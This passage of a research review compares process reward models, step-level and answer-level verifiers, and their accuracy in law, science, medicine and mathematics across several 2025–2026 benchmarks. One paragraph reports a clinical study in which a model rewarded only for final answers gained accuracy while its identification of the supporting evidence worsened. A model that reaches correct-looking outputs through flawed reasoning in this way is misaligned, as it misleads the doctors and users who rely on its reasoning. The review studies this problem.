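| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| All 14 subjects | 57.2% | +1.0 | +4.1 |

Models trained only on mathematics helped little in other subjects. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, the best publicly available one, added 4.8 points in mathematics but only 0.4 in law, 0.3 in biology and 0.1 in health.

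VersaPRM's gains were uneven. In law, the 7.9-point gain amounts to about 11 more correct answers out of 145, and accuracy was still only 43.9%. In health, VersaPRM beat the model it started from by one point, or one or two questions out of 140, so there is little evidence that the new training helped.

Zeng and colleagues trained one model on only the mathematics solutions and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The mixed sample gave better results both in mathematics and outside it, so familiarity with MMLU-Pro's format does not explain the overall improvement. But because the mixed sample included the subjects in the test, the result does not show how well the model would do on a subject missing from its training. The same limitation applies to the results from the mixtures of computer science papers in MSciNLI.

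Two other variations made little difference. Starting from ordinary Llama instead of the mathematics model gave similar results outside mathematics. Adding 73,829 steps with errors inserted by a language model did not significantly improve results, which suggests that inserted errors are less useful for training than the mistakes models make on their own.

### Step labels or answer labels

Labelling whole solutions as right or wrong requires only an answer key, so it takes far less work than labelling every step. Lee, Lee and colleagues (October 2025) compared the two kinds of label using VersaPRM's training solutions in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. For each kind of label, they trained a classifier, which returns a score directly, and a generative verifier, which writes out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. All four verifiers in the main comparison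 started from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

Each verifier picked the best of 16 solutions to questions in all 14 subjects. The table shows the accuracy of its choices for solutions by five language models.

| Solutions written by | Majority vote | Answer classifier | Step classifier | Generative answer verifier | Generative step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
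| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

The generative answer verifier did best with every set of solutions. How well the generative step verifier compared with the classifiers depended on the number of solutions, though Lee and colleagues describe it as uncompetitive. With four solutions to choose from, the generative step verifier averaged 60.9%, compared with 62.1% for the step classifier and 62.5% for the answer classifier. With 16, the three were level.

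In mathematics, by contrast, the step classifier beat the answer classifier when trained on steps with human labels. Earlier evidence in favour of step labels came mostly from mathematics, so it may not apply to subjects where the labels are noisier.

Lee and colleagues also tested the verifiers, without further training, on science questions from GPQA, medical exam questions from MedQA and law exams from LEXam. The generative answer verifier did best on GPQA. On the medical and law exams, both generative verifiers beat both classifiers. Of the two generative verifiers, the answer version did better than the step version on solutions by SmolLM3 and about as well on solutions by Gemma. Answer labels therefore transferred at least as well as step labels for choosing answers.

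Training on many subjects mattered much more for the classifiers than for the generative verifiers. When Lee and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each subject, both classifiers did far worse than their 14-subject versions, while the generative verifiers lost little and sometimes improved. But the pooled data contains about 14 times as many solutions as the average subject, so part of the classifiers' gain may come from quantity rather than variety. Classifiers take 0.0005 seconds per solution, compared with 0.057 for the generative answer verifier.

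Lee and colleagues attribute the weakness of step verifiers partly to the length of solutions. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of valid steps, independently of one another. It will pass 86% of sound five-step solutions but only 54% of sound 20-step ones. Their proof concerns $\Delta$, the error in the logarithm of a solution's score, and shows that for a step classifier

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

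Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\sigma^2$ is a lower bound on the average error variance per step. The term $2k\rho$ accounts for errors within $k$ steps of each other partly cancelling, and $\rho$ limits how strongly they cancel.

The measurements are better evidence than the proof. As solutions got longer, both step verifiers became considerably worse than the answer verifiers at predicting whether the final answer was right. In the proof for answer verifiers, Lee and colleagues derive a limit that does not grow with length, but only by assuming that the variance of the verifiers' error has such a limit. In the proof for step classifiers, they multiply the step scores, whereas the main experiments use the lowest one.

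Noisy labels are another possible cause. Randomly flipping step labels in the mathematics data made the step classifier much worse. But when the researchers replaced about 60% of the 14-subject step labels with labels from a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the classifier's accuracy rose only from 65.6% to 66.6%. Either the new labels were not much better or noise was not the main problem.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

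In ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions with human step labels, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. Step verifiers tend to reject these solutions, and Lee and colleagues count this as an error because they score each verdict against the final answer.

Accepting a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step is reasonable when the goal is to choose an answer, but a classifier that checks reasoning should reject it. A doctor who reads a model's argument for a diagnosis needs to know if a step misreads a test result, even if the diagnosis is right. Answer verifiers do use the intermediate steps, since their performance fell when the researchers swapped in steps from other solutions. But they give one verdict on the whole solution and do not learn to identify which step is wrong.

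Training a model with answer labels as the reward can also improve its answers while its reasoning gets worse. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026), rewarding a small Qwen model only for its final classification raised accuracy from 31.4% to 78.6%, while its F1 for identifying the right evidence fell from 35.3 to 18.4. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, argues that medicine, finance and science need a separate check of the reasoning because a correct answer can rest on a flawed argument.

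### Tests of individual steps in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of four verifier types with newer models, but two datasets from 2026 measure whether process reward models find faulty steps outside mathematics.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, collected 3,595 solutions by 15 language models to science questions and logic puzzles. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or judged all the steps correct. Those who annotated the science solutions had degrees in the subject. A model that checks the solutions is scored by the harmonic mean of how often it identifies the exact first wrong step in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a correct one.

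| Model | Biology | Physics | Chemistry | Computer science | Average, with five kinds of logic puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 22.9 | 34.6 | 32.5 | 20.1 | 26.5 |
| VersaPRM, 8B | 44.3 | 31.0 | 22.4 | 23.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted | 61.6 | 67.6 | 55.3 | 69.4 | 63.8 |

VersaPRM scored higher than the mathematics model on average, mainly because of its results in biology and the logic puzzles. It was 10 points behind in chemistry, although chemistry had been one of the subjects where it gained most in choosing answers. Nearly half of the chemistry errors were miscalculations, which may favor a model trained on mathematics. The most common errors in biology were false statements about the subject.

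VersaPRM's scores, though modest, may still slightly overstate its accuracy, because its training questions and LSR-Ben's science questions both come from MMLU-Pro, and Sun and colleagues chose its threshold separately for each subject using 40 labelled solutions. Across all the flawed solutions, it missed the first wrong step in 54% and flagged an earlier, valid step in 20%, so it correctly identified the first wrong step in only about a quarter.

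GPRM, a newer process reward model with 4 billion parameters, also did better in mathematics than in science. *GPRM* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.71 on the mathematics questions in PPE, a benchmark for reward models, and 0.58 on the science questions from GPQA.

In medicine, training on carefully checked step labels gave much better results. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, started with sound chains of medical reasoning, some written by experts and some by language models. Language models then planted errors in them, such as a missing safety check or an invented test result, and 86 physicians reviewed the output. The main score is the average of F1 for faulty steps and F1 for correct ones.

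| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on MedPRMBench | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4 |
| Best process reward model trained on mathematics | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 57.5 |
| Med-PRM, an earlier medical process reward model | 56.1 |

The best mathematics model found only 32% of the faulty steps. Med-PRM found 84% but also flagged many correct steps, so training on medical material was not enough to produce a good verifier for this test. Without the physicians' corrections, the share of faulty steps the new model found fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of sound chains with at least one false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%.

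How well medical training transferred to mathematics depended on which model Zheng and colleagues trained. After training on medical data alone, Qwen3-8B's score on ProcessBench rose from 10.8 to 55.3, higher than six of the nine mathematics models in the comparison. A Llama model trained on the same data scored 87.2 in medicine, slightly higher than Qwen, but only 25.2 on ProcessBench. A model's score in medicine was therefore a poor predictor of its score in mathematics.

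The score of 86.6 probably overstates how well the Qwen model would check ordinary medical reasoning, because the errors in its training and test data came from the same process. The model also caught some kinds of error far more often than others. It caught 97.5% of steps with an altered number, 69% of those with a missing safety check and 53% of those that skipped a necessary earlier step. It found 81% of the faulty steps in chains based on experts' reasoning, compared with 69% in chains based on a language model's.
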